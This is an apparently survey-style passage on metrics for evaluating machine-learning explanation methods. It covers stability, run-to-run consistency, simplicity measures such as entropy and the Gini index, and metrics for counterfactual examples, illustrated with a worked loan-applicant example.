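Stability and consistency metrics detect changes in explanations that have no basis in the model, whereas scrambling tests detect explanations that fail to change when they should. An explanation method is stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. It is consistent if repeated runs on the same input and model give the same explanation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists the two as separate requirements. A method can meet one without the other. Gradient explanations, for example, are consistent because computing them involves no randomness, but they can change abruptly between similar inputs.

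Stability and consistency differ from the robustness of the model, which means that the model's output changes little when its input does. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) made an almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The network was robust to this change, naming the same breed with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but its explanation was unstable, because the two gradient heatmaps looked very different. Dembinsky and colleagues avoid the word "robustness" for explanations to prevent confusion with the robustness of the model. Of their 41 groups of metrics, six concern stability and only two are mainly about consistency.

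### Measuring change between nearby inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the local Lipschitz estimate:

local Lipschitz estimate = the maximum, over inputs x′ within a distance ε of x, of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the explanation for x, and the double bars denote the length of a vector, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lower values mean more stability. Dividing by the distance between the inputs makes the same change in the explanation count ten times as much at a distance of 0.01 as at 0.1. No value is good in itself, so the metric is useful mainly for comparing methods.

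Some features, such as a yes-or-no answer, cannot change by a small amount. For these, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare an input only with nearby examples in the data. The loan applicant with all three features has three such neighbours, each lacking one feature and at a distance of 1. Without her salary, her Shapley values change from (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) to (0, 0.6, 0.2), a change of length 0.42. Her leave-one-out values change from (0, 0, 0.2) to (0, 0.6, 0.2), a change of length 0.6. The other neighbours produce no larger changes, so Shapley values are more stable than leave-one-out values in this example.

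Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, has no denominator:

max-sensitivity = the maximum, over inputs x′ within a distance r of x, of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

Max-sensitivity compares attributions within a fixed radius r of the input, without dividing their difference by the distance between inputs. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients jump where two pieces meet, and dividing that jump by ever smaller distances gives ever larger numbers. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, and an evaluator can estimate it by sampling random neighbours.

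Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed three relative metrics. All have the same numerator, the proportional change in the explanation, so that methods with large and small attributions can be compared:

relative stability = the maximum, over nearby x′ with the same predicted class, of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / D

The division inside the bars is done separately for each feature. D depends on the version, and a small minimum value keeps it from reaching zero. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability.

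| Metric | Denominator | What it corrects for |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Distance between the inputs | Some neighbours are further away than others |
| Max-sensitivity | None | Nothing, but the radius is fixed |
| Relative input stability | Proportional change in the input | Features have different scales |
| Relative representation stability | Proportional change in the activity of a layer inside the model | The model may process the two inputs differently |
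| Relative output stability | Change in the model's raw class scores | The model's response may differ, even if its internals are hidden |

### When an explanation ought to change

Stability cannot be the only aim, as the absolute value function f(x) = |x| shows. Its gradient is 1 for every positive x and −1 for every negative x. Between 0.01 and −0.01, the correct gradient therefore changes by 2 over a distance of 0.02, which gives a Lipschitz estimate of 100. For 0.001 and −0.001, the estimate is 1,000. An explanation that gives the value 5 for every input is useless, yet it scores 0, the best possible result. Yeh and colleagues make the same point about max-sensitivity, which a constant explanation always minimizes.

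The gradient of |x| changes sign at zero because raising x lowers the model's output on the negative side and raises it on the positive side. Instability is a fault only where the model's behaviour did not change, and Agarwal and colleagues likewise argue that an explanation should vary where the behaviour varies. Their metrics are meant to allow for this, but they only partly do so for |x|.

Relative input stability gives a mild result only because the explanation flips near zero. Going from 0.01 to −0.01 changes both the explanation and the input by 200%, so the ratio is 1. If the function is |x − 1| instead, the same flip occurs between 1.01 and 0.99, where the input changes by only 2% and the ratio is 101. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference in the ratio comes only from the position of zero on the input scale.

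Relative output stability does worse because the outputs at 0.01 and −0.01 are identical, so the denominator falls to its minimum and the ratio becomes enormous. The same problem occurs with the loan applicant, who scores 0.9 with or without her salary. Without it, the model depends entirely on her savings, and an explanation that reflects this change gets a very poor score.

Relative representation stability can account for the change, but only if the evaluator uses the layer where the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a network computes |x| in two steps. The first layer computes u = x + 10, and the second has two units, max(u − 10, 0) and max(10 − u, 0), which add up to |x|. When x goes from 0.01 to −0.01, the first layer's activity changes by 0.2%, which gives a ratio of about 1,000. In the second layer, the active unit switches off, a change of 100%, which gives a ratio of 2. The other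 unit starts from zero, so its proportional change is undefined, a weakness of all three formulas.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a random control on credit, bail and income datasets, making 50 small changes to each of 100 inputs per dataset. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output versions, by an average of 12.7%.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, so on |x| its output changes gradually around zero instead of jumping from −1 to 1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged gradient is 0.08 at 0.01 and −0.08 at −0.01, and the Lipschitz estimate drops from 100 to 8. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a general limit on how fast SmoothGrad's output can change as the input changes. The limit is looser for models with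 steeper gradients and for less noise, and it does not depend on the number of features.

The averaged value of 0.08 fairly summarises the neighbourhood, where upward and downward slopes nearly cancel out, but it poorly predicts the effect of a very small step from 0.01, where the slope is 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the real conflict is between accuracy at one input and accuracy averaged over its neighbourhood. Stability and faithfulness can otherwise improve together. Yeh and colleagues proved that smoothing does not worsen infidelity under certain conditions. On handwritten digits, smoothing reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But on ImageNet, the method with the lowest infidelity (0.04) also had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

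How much change to accept in an explanation also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that responds both to the object in a picture and to background noise, which matters only in some pictures. A programmer debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise. Someone who wants to learn about the objects needs the part that stays the same, and may reasonably want an explanation more stable than the model.

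### Running the method again

Consistency has a simpler standard because the input and the model stay the same. LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, estimate attributions from a random sample of altered inputs. Changing the random seed, which determines the sample, can therefore change the explanation.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures consistency as the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs:

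consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × the sum, over all pairs of the R runs, of the rank correlation between their attributions

Suppose the applicant's true Shapley values for salary and savings are both 0.3, and three runs estimate the values for salary, savings and record as (0.31, 0.29, 0.20), (0.28, 0.33, 0.19) and (0.32, 0.27, 0.21). The first and third runs rank the features identically, so their rank correlation is 1. The second run swaps salary and savings, so its correlation with each of the others is 0.5. The average over the three pairs is only 0.67, although every estimate is within 0.03 of the true value, because chance determines the order of the two tied features.

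A newer metric shows how far down a ranking can be trusted. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method many times and estimate the distribution of each feature's attributions. For two neighbouring features in the ranking, they calculate

separation = 1 − (area that the two distributions share / area that either one covers)

An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which all neighbours in the ranking are separated by at least a chosen threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments. If the attributions are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations between neighbours. The applicant's salary and record, at 0.3 and 0.2, pass if the standard deviation is below about 0.037. Salary and savings cannot pass, however accurate the estimates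 are.

Conti and colleagues ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, SHAP's k-stability equalled or exceeded LIME's on every input in two datasets, and on 96% and 74% of inputs in the other two. DiCE was sometimes close to random. SHAP was almost free of chance variation on the first two datasets because its sample was large enough. More computation can therefore make a method more consistent, but it cannot correct one that measures the wrong thing. Conti and colleagues note that a completely unfaithful method gets a perfect score if it always returns the same distinct numbers.

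Other recent results also show that LIME's consistency depends on the setting:

- *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's.
- *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested models that predict the course of business processes. LIME became less consistent as the recorded sequences of steps grew longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for a model built from decision trees.
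- *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained each of 100 images ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.889 for ordinary LIME, and 0.852 and 0.723 for two variants that use more realistic fillings for the removed regions.

Settings other than the seed can also change an explanation. Suppose LIME explains |x| at 0.01 by sampling from a normal distribution centred on that point and fitting a straight line. The line has a slope of about 0.95 if the standard deviation is 0.005, but about 0.08 if it is 0.1. Given enough samples, each setting produces almost the same slope for every seed. The two slopes differ because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. Variation with the seed or the sample size has no such justification.

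Chance variation can also distort stability scores. If explanations from two runs on one input typically differ by 0.05, two inputs that are 0.001 apart will give a Lipschitz estimate of about 50, even if nothing relevant changed. Using the same seed for both inputs avoids this. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, LIME's rankings agreed better between two representations of the data with a shared seed than between two runs on unchanged data with different seeds.

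The same problem probably affects the largest recent comparison on tabular data. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, a form of leave-one-out, on 32 datasets and three types of model. Average sensitivity is the mean change in the explanation over 20 small random changes to the input. The faithfulness estimate, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares attributions with the effect of altering features. The table gives averages for models with an F1 score of 90 to 95%, on inputs that all three models classified correctly.

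| Method | Average sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.36 | 0.28 |
| Feature ablation | 0.64 | 0.82 |

LIME was the most stable method and the least faithful, much like the constant explanation of |x|. Feature ablation scored high on faithfulness partly because the metric, like the method, alters features and records the effect. Kernel SHAP used only 200 samples per explanation for datasets that averaged 93 features, so much of its apparent instability may be sampling noise. LIME's mean max-sensitivity in this group was 0.17, slightly below its average sensitivity. A maximum cannot be lower than the average of the same changes, so the two metrics must have used different perturbations or settings.

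Average sensitivity can also hide rare failures. On inputs that all the models got wrong, feature ablation's max-sensitivity reached 72.6 in one group of models, although its average sensitivity there never exceeded 0.9.

### Agreement between equally accurate models

Some authors also apply consistency across models and expect models trained on the same data to receive similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because models can reach the same output in different ways.

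In the earlier example of two equally accurate loan models, one might compute 0.1 + 0.6 × salary + 0.2 × record, while the other uses savings in place of salary. For an applicant with all three features, the correct attributions to salary, savings and record are (0.6, 0, 0.2) for the first model and (0, 0.6, 0.2) for the second. An explanation of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) for both would satisfy the consistency requirement but be wrong about each model.

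*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction have different explanations. The study trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets, and compared their SHAP attributions only for inputs to which all five gave the same label. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between attributions was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the linear one. For defendants whom both types of model rated as likely to reoffend, SHAP attributed the prediction mainly to prior convictions in one model and to age in the other.

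To show that the type of model causes the gap, Thackshanaramana also compared pairs of models trained on identical data. Two models from XGBoost, a tree-based program, agreed perfectly even with different seeds, while XGBoost and the linear model had a correlation of only 0.37. The perfect agreement is weak evidence because XGBoost makes no random choices during training with its default settings, so changing the seed normally produces the same model. Neural networks, whose training does involve chance, disagreed substantially in 34.4% of comparisons with one another.

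This disagreement doesn't make the SHAP values wrong, because models that assign the same label can be different functions, and a faithful method has to reflect their differences. But it matters to someone who wants to learn about reoffending itself, or to a defendant who is given one model's reasons as the reasons for a decision. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations for each input. Where this average exceeded 0.7, a further model agreed 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% where it was below 0.5. A low average indicates that the reasons depend on the choice of model, even if every explanation is faithful.

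### Manipulated inputs and models

Random perturbations show how an explanation responds to ordinary noise. An attacker searches for a small change to the input that alters the explanation as much as possible without changing the model's output. Yeh and colleagues cite attacks that greatly changed an image's heatmap without visibly changing the image. A metric for resistance to such attacks records the largest change in the explanation that a search finds. The 20 random changes used by Pereira and colleagues are a much weaker test than such a search, though even a thorough search can miss the worst case. A mathematical limit like the one for SmoothGrad covers every possible change, but it does not guarantee that the explanation is accurate.

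The owner of a model can also manipulate the model itself. LIME and SHAP query it on artificial inputs, which often look different from real ones. A bank's model could detect these inputs and score them by salary, while scoring real applicants by their neighbourhood. The explanations would then attribute its decisions to salary, which is in a sense correct for the artificial inputs but would mislead anyone asking how the bank treats its customers.

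Gradients can also be manipulated by altering the model, because a model's outputs on real data do not fully determine its slopes. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a finding that two models with the same predictions can have radically different internal workings. They count resistance to manipulated inputs and to manipulated models as part of stability, and found ten publications with metrics for the former and four for the latter. Metrics for manipulated models compare explanations before and after someone alters the model while preserving its predictions. A large difference is not always a fault in the explanation method, since the altered model may use different features, as the two loan models do.

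### Changing data

Most of these metrics assume a fixed model and fixed data, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs can change over time (concept drift). For example, a bank may retrain its model after a recession and find that savings now matter more than salary. Last year's explanation of an application would then be out of date, but a metric that penalized any change would give a worse score for updating it.

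Stefanowski observes that existing metrics describe single points in time, and presents work that uses changes in explanations to study drift. One project represented a model by a set of typical examples and measured how far these moved between two periods, which helped to detect drift in both artificial and real data. Another grouped similar inputs and found a shared change for each group that would give its members a different output. Comparing the directions of these changes before and after a drift showed which groups the drift had affected. Both projects depend on explanations that respond to changes in the model, so chance variation between runs could produce false alarms.

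## Simplicity

A faithful and consistent explanation may still be too long to read. Simplicity metrics measure an explanation's size, because the effort it takes to understand depends partly on the reader, whom a program cannot observe. The usual reason for preferring smaller explanations, given by Dembinsky and colleagues, is that people have limited mental capacity and struggle when they get too much information at once.

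In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) cite research in psychology and philosophy that favours simple, broadly applicable explanations. They add that this research assumed the explanations were true. Explanations of machine-learning models may be false, so the preference for simplicity does not automatically apply to them. Experiments are needed to determine whether people understand shorter explanations better.

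### Counting the parts

The most direct metrics count something, and what they count depends on the kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Size |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Features with a value other than zero, or above a threshold |
| Decision tree | Levels, questions or end points |
| Set of rules | Rules, or conditions per rule |
| Examples | Number of examples |
| Written text | Words or sentences |

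Even for one kind of explanation, the best way to count its size depends on the reader's task. A decision tree with four levels of questions can contain 15 questions, but a loan applicant following her own case answers only four. The number of levels is therefore the better measure for her, while an auditor who has to check the whole tree needs the total number of questions.

Rules raise a similar problem. "Approve if the salary is adequate" and "approve if the savings are adequate" each have one condition, and both rules apply to an applicant with an adequate salary and adequate savings. Some metrics penalize this overlap. Changing the second rule to "approve if the salary is inadequate and the savings are adequate" removes the overlap but adds a condition.

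For attributions, counting non-zero values gives 3 for the loan applicant's Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) and 1 for her leave-one-out values (0, 0, 0.2). A sampling error of 0.001 is enough to turn a zero into a counted feature. A threshold fixes that, but the evaluator has to choose it, and the choice affects the count. With a threshold of 0.25, the Shapley count drops to 2.

### Entropy and the Gini index

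Entropy needs no threshold because it takes the size of each value into account. Bhatt and colleagues first turn the attributions into shares of the total, ignoring their signs:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|)

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

A share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. The applicant's Shapley values have shares of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, so their entropy is 0.368 + 0.368 + 0.347 = 1.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is close to the maximum for three features, ln 3 = 1.10. The leave-one-out values give the whole share to the repayment record, so their entropy is 0, the minimum.

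Raising e to the entropy converts it into an equivalent number of equally important features, which is easier to interpret. The Shapley values come to 2.95 features and the leave-one-out values to 1. Bhatt and colleagues combined several attributions for an image of a handwritten 4 to get a simpler one. The simplest single method had an entropy of 3.69 and their best combination 3.21, or about 40 and 25 equally important pixels. They note that an explanation of an image would get the lowest possible score by putting all the attribution on a single pixel, and suggest that tabular data may suit this kind of optimization better.

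Plain averaging can make explanations more complex. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of the attributions (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy for two features, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An evaluator who averages explanations to make them more stable may therefore make them less simple.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is the main alternative. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it to the absolute values of attributions. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, the formula in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) is

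Gini index = 1 − 2 × the sum, over k from 1 to n, of p₍ₖ₎ × (n − k + 0.5) / n

The score is 0 when attribution is spread evenly across the features and close to 1 when a few features have nearly all of it. The Shapley values score 0.08 and the leave-one-out values score 0.67, the maximum for three features.

Entropy and the Gini index treat unused features differently. If five features share the attribution equally, the entropy is ln 5 = 1.61 whether the model has 10 features or 1,000, while the Gini index rises from 0.5 to 0.995. Entropy reflects how much the reader has to take in, and the Gini index reflects how selective the explanation is. Pereira and colleagues note, however, that the maximum entropy is the logarithm of the number of features, so entropy's range varies between datasets. Some evaluators divide entropy by this maximum, which gives 0.70 for 10 features and 0.23 for 1,000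 in this example. The divided version therefore measures selectiveness too.

Entropy and the Gini index can also disagree about which of two explanations is simpler. Suppose that a model has 21 features:

| Metric | Two features with half each | One feature with 0.9, twenty sharing 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero features | 2 | 21 |
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Gini index (higher is simpler) | 0.90 | 0.85 |

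Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared six attribution methods on real photographs, using six image networks, and found that entropy and the Gini index ranked different methods first. Their own method, ERIG, had the lowest entropy on every network, but an older method, IDGI, had the highest Gini index on five. They explain that IDGI produces a few extremely large values, which raise the Gini index, while ERIG leaves less background noise, which lowers entropy. They computed the two metrics on differently processed versions of the heatmaps, so the difference may not be due to the formulas alone.

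### Short explanations that leave out what matters

By both metrics, the simplest explanation of the applicant's score assigns nothing to salary and savings, although most of the score depends on them. This attribution would mislead a reader who took it as a summary of the score. Entropy cannot detect the problem because its formula does not involve the model. An attribution that assigned everything to a feature the bank never uses would also have an entropy of 0.

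Simplicity can be misleading in practice too. *GANMEX* studied heatmaps that explain why a network chose one class over a similar one. It used the Gini index to measure their sparsity, because similar classes differ in few places and sparser heatmaps should therefore be more likely to be correct. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero produced heatmaps about as sparse as those from the best methods, but the paper suggests this may be partly because it wrongly hides key features. With a black baseline, for instance, Integrated Gradients assigns no importance to black pixels, however much the network relies on them.

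Some researchers have equated simplicity with a clean appearance. Subhash and colleagues describe 2015 work in which researchers judged Guided Backprop's heatmaps clearer than those of the plain gradient. But Guided Backprop's heatmaps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights.

The opposite error is to mark down an explanation because the model is complicated. If a model gives 100 features equal weight and they contribute equally, an attribution with 100 equal values is correct, and its entropy is ln 100 = 4.61. An attribution with lower entropy would misrepresent the model. Bhatt and colleagues accept that an evenly spread explanation counts as complex even if it is faithful. Entropy is therefore most useful for comparing explanations of the same output, since a difference between explanations of different models may come from the models themselves. *Concise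 Explanations of Neural Networks*, for instance, used the Gini index to study whether a different training method makes a network's attributions sparser.

### Size at a fixed level of faithfulness

One remedy is to ask how many features an explanation needs to reach a given level of faithfulness. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez call this number the effective complexity:

effective complexity = the smallest k for which the average loss is below ε when the top k features keep their values and the others vary

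The loss measures how far the output moves from the original, and ε is the tolerance. For the loan applicant, let the loss be the absolute change in her score, and let each feature that is not kept be 0 or 1 with equal probability. We again break ties in the order salary, savings, record.

| Features kept | Average change, Shapley order | Average change, leave-one-out order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 (salary) | 0.15 (record) |
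| 2 | 0.10 (salary, savings) | 0 (record, salary) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.12, the Shapley order needs one feature and the leave-one-out order needs two. With a tolerance of 0.05, leave-one-out still needs two, but Shapley needs three because its second feature, savings, adds nothing once salary is fixed. Leave-one-out no longer wins automatically, but the better order depends on the tolerance, so an evaluator should report results for several tolerances. The average can also hide large changes. If only the record is kept, the score usually stays at 0.9, but it falls to 0.3 in a quarter of cases.

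Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez first tested effective complexity on a mathematical function with six inputs, two of which have no effect. The gradient gave non-zero values to the four active inputs, but its effective complexity was 3 because one of the four had little effect at the point being explained. Random attributions had an effective complexity of 6.

They then explained how a network had assigned a topic to a news report about men accused of plotting a coup. All three methods gave non-zero values to 25 words, so a simple count could not distinguish them. Effective complexity was 17 for the gradient, 13 for the gradient multiplied by the input and 6 for Integrated Gradients. To check these results, the researchers kept only those 17, 13 or 6 words and replaced the rest with random ones. The predicted topic stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of trials respectively. Integrated Gradients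 therefore gave a much shorter explanation that was about as faithful as the others.

This was a single news report, and texts full of random words are unfamiliar input, which distorts removal tests. Integrated Gradients found a small group of words that was usually enough, but it ranked the individual words poorly, with a correlation of 0.20 between its values and the effect of varying each word alone.

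An evaluator can also fix the size and compare faithfulness, as ERASER does by testing rationales that contain the same share of the input's words. Either way, each explanation has a size and a faithfulness score, and one explanation is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one.

### Scattered pixels and compact regions

Another flaw of entropy and the Gini index, which matters most for images, is that they ignore where values are located. Myana and colleagues point out that scrambling a heatmap's pixels leaves both metrics unchanged, even if the result looks like static.

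Suppose a 100-by-100-pixel heatmap divides its attribution equally among 100 pixels. The entropy is ln 100 = 4.61 whether those pixels form a 10-by-10 block or are scattered. But a viewer would find the block simpler, since it is a single region that "the bird's head" might describe completely. The LATEC benchmark, which compares metrics for image heatmaps, likewise found that complexity metrics ranked compact heatmaps as complex.

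Dembinsky and colleagues found 51 publications that proposed metrics for size, but only two that proposed metrics that take position into account. One of these two metrics measures the area of the smallest box that contains all the important pixels. The other adds up the differences in attribution between neighbouring pixels. A third approach divides the image into squares, averages the attribution within each and then computes entropy. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) does this at several scales.

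The table applies when the block exactly fills one 10-by-10 square and each scattered pixel is in a separate square, with none touching another or the edge of the image.

| Metric (lower is simpler) | Block | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Area of the box | 100 | Most of the image |
| Differences between neighbours | 0.4 | 4 |
| Entropy after averaging in squares | 0 | 4.61 |

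Each of these metrics has a weakness. Two compact blocks in opposite corners need a box that covers nearly the whole image. An attribution spread evenly over every pixel singles out nothing, yet it gets the best possible score for differences between neighbours because it has none. Averaging depends on the grid, so a block that straddles four squares equally scores ln 4 = 1.39 instead of the 0 it would score if it fell within one. Using several scales, or also reporting ordinary entropy, makes these failures easier to notice.

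Myana and colleagues take a related approach and measure noise, meaning variation between nearby pixels that has no spatial structure. Across methods and networks, their two noise metrics had correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 with two stability metrics, max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate, so noisy heatmaps tended to be unstable. Correlations with entropy, the Gini index and measures of heatmap compressibility were at most 0.66. Part of the agreement with the two stability metrics may come from the scale of the attributions, which neither they nor the noise metrics correct for. Correlations with relative input stability, which does correct for scale, were only 0.52 to 0.55.

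Another remedy is to count regions or concepts instead of pixels. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that process documents, combines attributions within groups of features before calculating entropy or effective complexity. A hundred pixels that form a bird's eye can then count as one item.

As before, grouping the loan applicant's salary and savings as "money" makes her Shapley and leave-one-out values agree. Both then have an entropy of 0.56, whereas the ungrouped Shapley values had 1.08 and the leave-one-out values had 0. This works only if the evaluator recalculates the attributions by removing each group as a whole. Adding up the original leave-one-out values within the group still gives money 0, so the misleading entropy of 0 remains. Larger groups also make any explanation look simpler, and a single group containing every feature has an entropy of 0, so the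 explanations being compared must use the same groups.

### Five features or three prototypes

Counting groups leaves open how much information one item may contain. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compare the features in an explanation to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar, and measure the two separately. They assess the features by measuring the mutual information between the simplified features and the originals, and between the simplified features and the model's predictions. A good simplification discards detail but keeps the information relevant to the prediction.

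One test of mutual information used a model that identified the copyists of a medieval Bible from ten measurements of the writing. Replacing exact measurements with ranges reduced the information shared with the originals from 8.80 to 0.92, but reduced the information about the prediction only from 0.49 to 0.41. Overwriting three randomly chosen measurements with a meaningless value raised the estimated information about the prediction to 0.51. Processing cannot add information, so these estimates contain errors. In the case examined, LIME also gave an incorrect explanation when it used the overwritten features. Mutual information is thus only a rough guide to whether a simplification has kept the information a particular explanation needs.

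It is hard to say whether an explanation with five features is simpler than one with three prototypes. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation cognitive chunks, and observe that a prototype can contain far more information than a feature. If the prototypes are past loan applications with 20 entries each, three of them contain 60 values. But an experienced loan officer may recognize each application at a glance as a familiar type of borrower, while a first-time applicant has to read every entry.

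Dembinsky and colleagues list file size as a measure that works for any explanation, but it measures storage rather than reading effort. Three photographs take up far more space than the names of five features, though a person may grasp the photographs sooner. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that no single implementation of their metrics can cover every kind of explanation, and they count examples and features separately. A fair comparison between five features and three prototypes would have to measure the reader's effort, for example by timing how long people take to predict the model's output correctly, and so would need human subjects.

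The acceptable size of an explanation also depends on the reader. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. A doctor at a patient's bedside has little time to read an explanation, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one.

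## Metrics for counterfactuals, surrogate models and concepts

Most of the metrics so far apply to attributions. Counterfactual examples, surrogate models and concept explanations describe different things about a model, so they need different metrics.

Suppose a bank approves a loan whenever income minus debt is at least 30, in thousands of dollars. It rejects an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, because the difference is only 20. She would get the loan with an income of 50 and the same debt, or with an income of 45 and a debt of 15. The usual metrics give conflicting rankings of these two counterfactual examples, written (50, 20) and (45, 15).

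### Scoring a counterfactual example

Validity is the share of counterfactual examples that receive the desired output from the model. Both examples here receive it, since each leaves exactly 30. Sparsity is the number of features that change, and proximity is the distance from the original input. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while summed distance is the sum of their absolute values.

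| Metric (lower is better) | (50, 20) | (45, 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 1 | 2 |
| Straight-line distance | 10 | 7.07 |
| Summed distance | 10 | 10 |

The first example scores better on sparsity, the second scores better on straight-line distance, and the two tie on summed distance. The tie disappears if the evaluator rescales the features, as *FlowCF* (2026) does by dividing each numerical feature by its standard deviation. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20 and debts 5, the summed distances become 0.5 and 1.25, so the first example is closer. If the standard deviations are swapped, the distances are 2 and 1.25, so the second is closer. With rescaling, the result therefore depends on how much incomes and debts vary among other applicants.

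Definitions also vary between papers. In *FlowCF*, sparsity is the share of features that change, so lower is better. In one of the two protocols in *CounterFlowNet* (2026), it is the share of features that stay the same, so higher is better.

*FlowCF* averages sparsity and proximity over valid examples only, which can make a method that often fails look better than it is. Suppose one applicant needs a change of 10 and another a change of 40. A method that succeeds only for the first has an average distance of 10, while a method that succeeds for both has an average of 25. Similarly, in a benchmark in *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), AReS produced closer examples than the two methods it was compared with when it succeeded. But AReS looks for one fixed change that works for everybody, and on census data it succeeded for only 17% of people.

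A counterfactual example can also describe a person who could hardly exist, so some metrics measure closeness to real data. The literature on counterfactual examples usually calls this plausibility, although it concerns the data and not what people expect. One version measures the distance from the example to the nearest real input with the desired output, and another measures the average distance to a sample of such inputs. Suppose the bank's approved applicants are (45, 14), (80, 20) and (90, 20). The nearest is 1.0 away from the example (45, 15) and 7.8 away from the example (50, 20), but the average distances are 27.2 and 25.9, so (45, 15) scores better on the first version and (50, 20) on the second. Furman and colleagues instead fit a statistical model to the data and use it to calculate how probable each example is.

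Diversity applies when an applicant receives several counterfactual examples to choose from. *CounterFlowNet* measures it as the average share of features that differ between two examples. The pair (50, 20) and (51, 19) gets the maximum score because both features differ, even though the two suggestions are nearly the same. The pair (50, 20) and (40, 10) gets the same score but offers a real choice between earning more and owing less.

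Actionability measures whether the person could make the suggested change. *FCx* (2026) reports the share of examples that satisfy a list of logical constraints, which could include a rule that age cannot decrease. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lets users name the features they are willing to change. If our applicant's salary is fixed, only (40, 10) is actionable. In the original units, (40, 10) and (50, 20) score the same on sparsity and on both distances, so choosing between them requires information about the applicant.

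Furman and colleagues compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using the same models and data splits, and no method was best on every metric. Among methods that explain one input at a time, CADEX produced the closest examples and DiCE changed the fewest features, but their examples looked less like real data than those from PPCEF and CCHVAE. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets. Methods that changed few features also tended to stay close to the original input, while methods that produced more diverse examples tended to produce ones less like real data.

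### What a counterfactual example claims

A counterfactual example is valid if the model gives the stated output for the stated input, which a single run of the model can check. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that every valid example therefore matches the model by construction. Checking validity can rule out examples with the wrong output, but it cannot rank the rest.

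Readers usually infer more than this from an example. Someone told that she would get the loan with an income of 60 will wrongly assume that 50 is not enough. Someone told (50, 10) will assume that she has to reduce her debt, although the higher income is sufficient. A few more runs of the model can test these implied claims. For (45, 15), undoing either change leaves 25 and loses the loan, so both changes are necessary.

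Altmeyer and colleagues define a faithful example more broadly, as one consistent with what the model has learned about the data. They illustrate this with a picture of a handwritten 9 that three methods altered until a network confidently classified it as a 7. One altered picture was almost indistinguishable from the original 9. The most convincing 7 came from REVISE, which uses a separate model of what real digits look like, so the picture's realism may depend little on the network being explained.

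Their metric first generates inputs from the classifier itself. It starts with a random input, repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the score for the desired class, and adds a little noise at each step. Then

unfaithfulness = the average distance from the counterfactual example to the generated inputs

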